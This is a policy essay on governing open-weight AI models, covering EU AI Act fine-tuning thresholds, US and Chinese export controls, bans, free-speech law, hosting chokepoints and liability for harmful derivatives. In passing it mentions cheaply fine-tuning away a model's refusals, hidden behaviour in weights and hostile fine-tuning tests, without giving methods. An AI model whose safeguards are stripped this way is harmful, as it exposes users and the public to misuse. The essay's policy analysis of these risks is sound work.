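|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning of the larger Olmo 3 model on 10,000 examples | 1.3 × 10^18 operations | About 3.7 × 10^23 | No |
| Training a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 7.7 × 10^20 operations | About 3.3 × 10^22, if the original figure is unknown | No |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | Roughly 3 times the base model's | One third of the base model's | Yes, if Cursor's figure is right |

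A new provider has to document only its own changes. If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells the product there, that company counts as the model's provider.

The one-third compute threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a modification is. Someone who used little compute to train away a model's refusals and uploaded the result would stay far below the threshold.

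### American policy before Kimi K3

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights for President Biden and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, build up the ability to evaluate them, and act if the evidence changed.

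In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover open weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. American export law generally doesn't cover published information, so a developer that releases its weights largely removes them from export controls.

Export controls can be very powerful over a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable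 came back on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The department never published the order, but a letter was enough because Anthropic ran the models itself.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable returned. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand was so high the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Moonshot published the weights that month, which let other companies serve the customers it didn't have the chips for.

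The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that officials had been considering putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, or using an executive order to impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. A source close to the government expected pressure through procurement rules and threats of sanctions rather than a direct ban. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

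On 4 August the White House told American developers that its new testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The framework comes from an executive order President Trump signed in June, and companies submit their models voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption probably matters less than it sounds, because Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was unlikely to volunteer, and the government can test published weights without a developer's help. Government evaluators at CAISI had already judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier.

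The firmest American rule so far applies to the government's own computers. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July and published in October, requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on them. Agencies can ask for exceptions within 60 days, and the order does not cover national security systems (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, 2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

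The department objected that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, collects personal details when people open accounts, and could pass what officials type to the Chinese authorities. It also cited flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of these objections applies to a downloaded model running on an agency's own machine, but hidden behaviour in the weights would be a reason to exclude that too.

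In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China finished a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. They compared the situation to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They warned that models are harder to find than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the Republican chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

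The Straits Times reports in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that the Trump administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

### Bills in Congress

Two of the bills before Congress in late 2026 would have the federal government assess AI systems. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the federal testing centre a statutory basis and direct it to measure the risks of frontier systems. A House committee approved it 29 to 0, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026). The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department support American open models and publish assessments of leading open models from foreign adversaries. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according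 to its sponsor's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

Other bills would give the government stronger powers. A "kill switch" bill would let it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such an order could take effect within minutes on a hosted model, but for open weights it could reach only the companies that host them. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries unless the agencies got approval first (MeriTalk, 2025).

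*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand the reporting of safety incidents, require audits where AI helps build new AI, and override only state laws that are less strict. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

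### China's support for openness and demand for control

China's government is the only one that can easily act before release on most of the leading open-weight models. Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, National Law Review reports, and Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but both figures show how much developers elsewhere depend on the Chinese government's decisions.

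In July President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this as a promise, because Xi went on to say that AI must be secure and controllable. Openness has helped Chinese companies find users, investors and staff abroad, and it suits companies that have too few chips to serve everyone. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to end this openness, since it already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

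That same month, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited outright and 26 would need licences, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

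China's draft export controls cover the weights and source code of some large models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the technical thresholds as 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Models trained on "important data", which the authorities define as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, would also need licences. Reports differ on how these conditions combine. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the size threshold applies to models trained on important data, while an account affiliated with state television wrote that models trained on such data would need a licence whatever their size.

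Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it above the size threshold. But the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, so Moonshot's existing weights would stay available. A successor might need approval, though open-source exports would go through simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing. Customers abroad could also keep using many Chinese services through an API or website without a licence.

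One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they license a listed technology abroad, sell it, or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. The prohibitions and licences depend on a final version of the list, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. According to the state-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company had confirmed this. If the account is true, the registration requirement has so far not stopped China's best-known open developer from releasing its models.

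### What a ban would miss

The strongest practical argument against banning open models is that copies would stay in circulation after the ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, as relayed by Slashdot, that banning China's open-source models is "ultimately impossible". The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would treat an American company that runs such a model on its own servers, a version improved by an American startup, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban that covered derivatives would need reliable records of where models came from, which public labels often don't provide.

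A ban would also mostly affect people who obey the law. According to the House committees, the person who broke into several South Korean banks around the end of September used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have affected that attacker, but it would affect startups. Nearly half the founders who answered a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, though the share among all businesses may be lower because the survey covered Y Combinator's own network.

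Rules in one country also leave releases elsewhere untouched, such as the Chinese models that came out within weeks of gpt-oss.

These objections are persuasive against a ban meant to stop attackers, but much weaker against rules meant to protect a government's own data or reduce its dependence on a foreign supplier. The order on DeepSeek, for example, can work even if millions of people elsewhere keep their copies.

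### Whether weights are speech

An American ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read ideas in a list of trillions of numbers, although researchers do publish weights for others to study. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects weights, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless.

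Free-speech protection would not make every restriction unlawful. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. By that reasoning, a rule about a model's ability to write working cyberattacks would be easier to defend than one about its political answers. The House committees object partly to the priorities and assumptions that Chinese developers build into their models, and a ban on private use based on that objection would be legally risky. The Supreme Court has also upheld Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad.

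A rule requiring permission before publication would need especially careful design. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and justify any refusal, with prompt review by a court. A testing agency could meet similar conditions by working to a fixed deadline and going to court to block a release. Rules about what the government itself buys raise far fewer of these problems.

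### Chokepoints and mandatory tests

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting is the most obvious chokepoint for a model as large as Kimi K3, because most users have to rent access to it. A government could require hosts to check who their customers are, keep logs and block clear abuse. This would restore several of the controls Moonshot gave up, at least for customers of hosts that comply.

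If hosting rules are too harsh, customers will move to other providers. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, warned that scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models would "drive startups to sketchier providers". Hosting rules would also have little effect on models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Governments could still restrict those models at the download site, but a banned file can reappear on another site under a new name.

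Governments can also restrict access to chips. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lawmakers also want to use the annual defence bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Such limits could slow the training of Kimi K3's successors but would not change what people can do with K3 itself.

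The mandatory testing Amodei proposes would take place before release. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, opposes a regulatory regime because he thinks it would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. The risk of obsolescence is a good reason not to write specific test questions into law, but a weaker reason to have no requirement, since the law could require testing and let an agency update the tests.

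A test that applied only to domestic developers would not cover foreign releases, but a government could require hosted models to meet the same standard. American cloud companies could then offer a Chinese model only after it had passed, and evaluators could test the published weights without the developer's help. Anyone with enough chips of their own could still run a model that hadn't passed. Under the Manhattan Institute's antitrust proposal, the open-weight models that companies release would also have to pass independent risk evaluations first.

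For any of this to reduce misuse, the tests have to include hostile fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss.

### Who answers for harm

The AI Act determines which companies have to document and test a model, but not who has to compensate people harmed by it. For example, a Chinese company could publish a model, and a second company could fine-tune it on medical text, accidentally weakening its safeguards. A third could compress it, and a fourth could sell it to clinics as a chatbot. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a patient was hurt, the Act would not settle who owed the patient compensation.

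The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume part of it.

The patient's clearest claim is against the firm that sold the chatbot, because it is the manufacturer of the finished product. The company that fine-tuned the model may also count as a manufacturer, because the directive covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. The fine-tuner can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part it didn't change, but this is hard when all of a model's weights work together. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full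 amount from any of them.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter would usually be exempt, while a company that built the adapter into a product would be liable for its defects. The original developer's position is less clear, because a free download can still be part of a business, as Kimi K3's revenue clause shows.

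The United States has no federal law that settles who is liable when a modified open model causes harm, so an injured person would mostly rely on state rules about negligence and defective products. California's legislature passed a bill on developers' responsibility, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. Responsibility would have shifted to whoever modified the model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

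The original developer should arguably be liable for cheap modifications, such as removing the model's refusals, because it can foresee them and test for them before release. The argument for liability is weaker when a later company introduced a defect that the developer could neither see nor prevent. A court would have to determine which had happened, and the companies involved may not have kept the older versions of the model needed to tell.

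Licences don't settle who is liable either. The MIT licence disclaims all liability, which may protect a developer against the companies that download its model, but the patient never agreed to it. The patient will probably sue the chatbot firm, whose name is on the product. If that firm loses, it may have trouble recovering the money, because the account it downloaded the model from could be anonymous and the original developer could be in a country that won't enforce the judgment.
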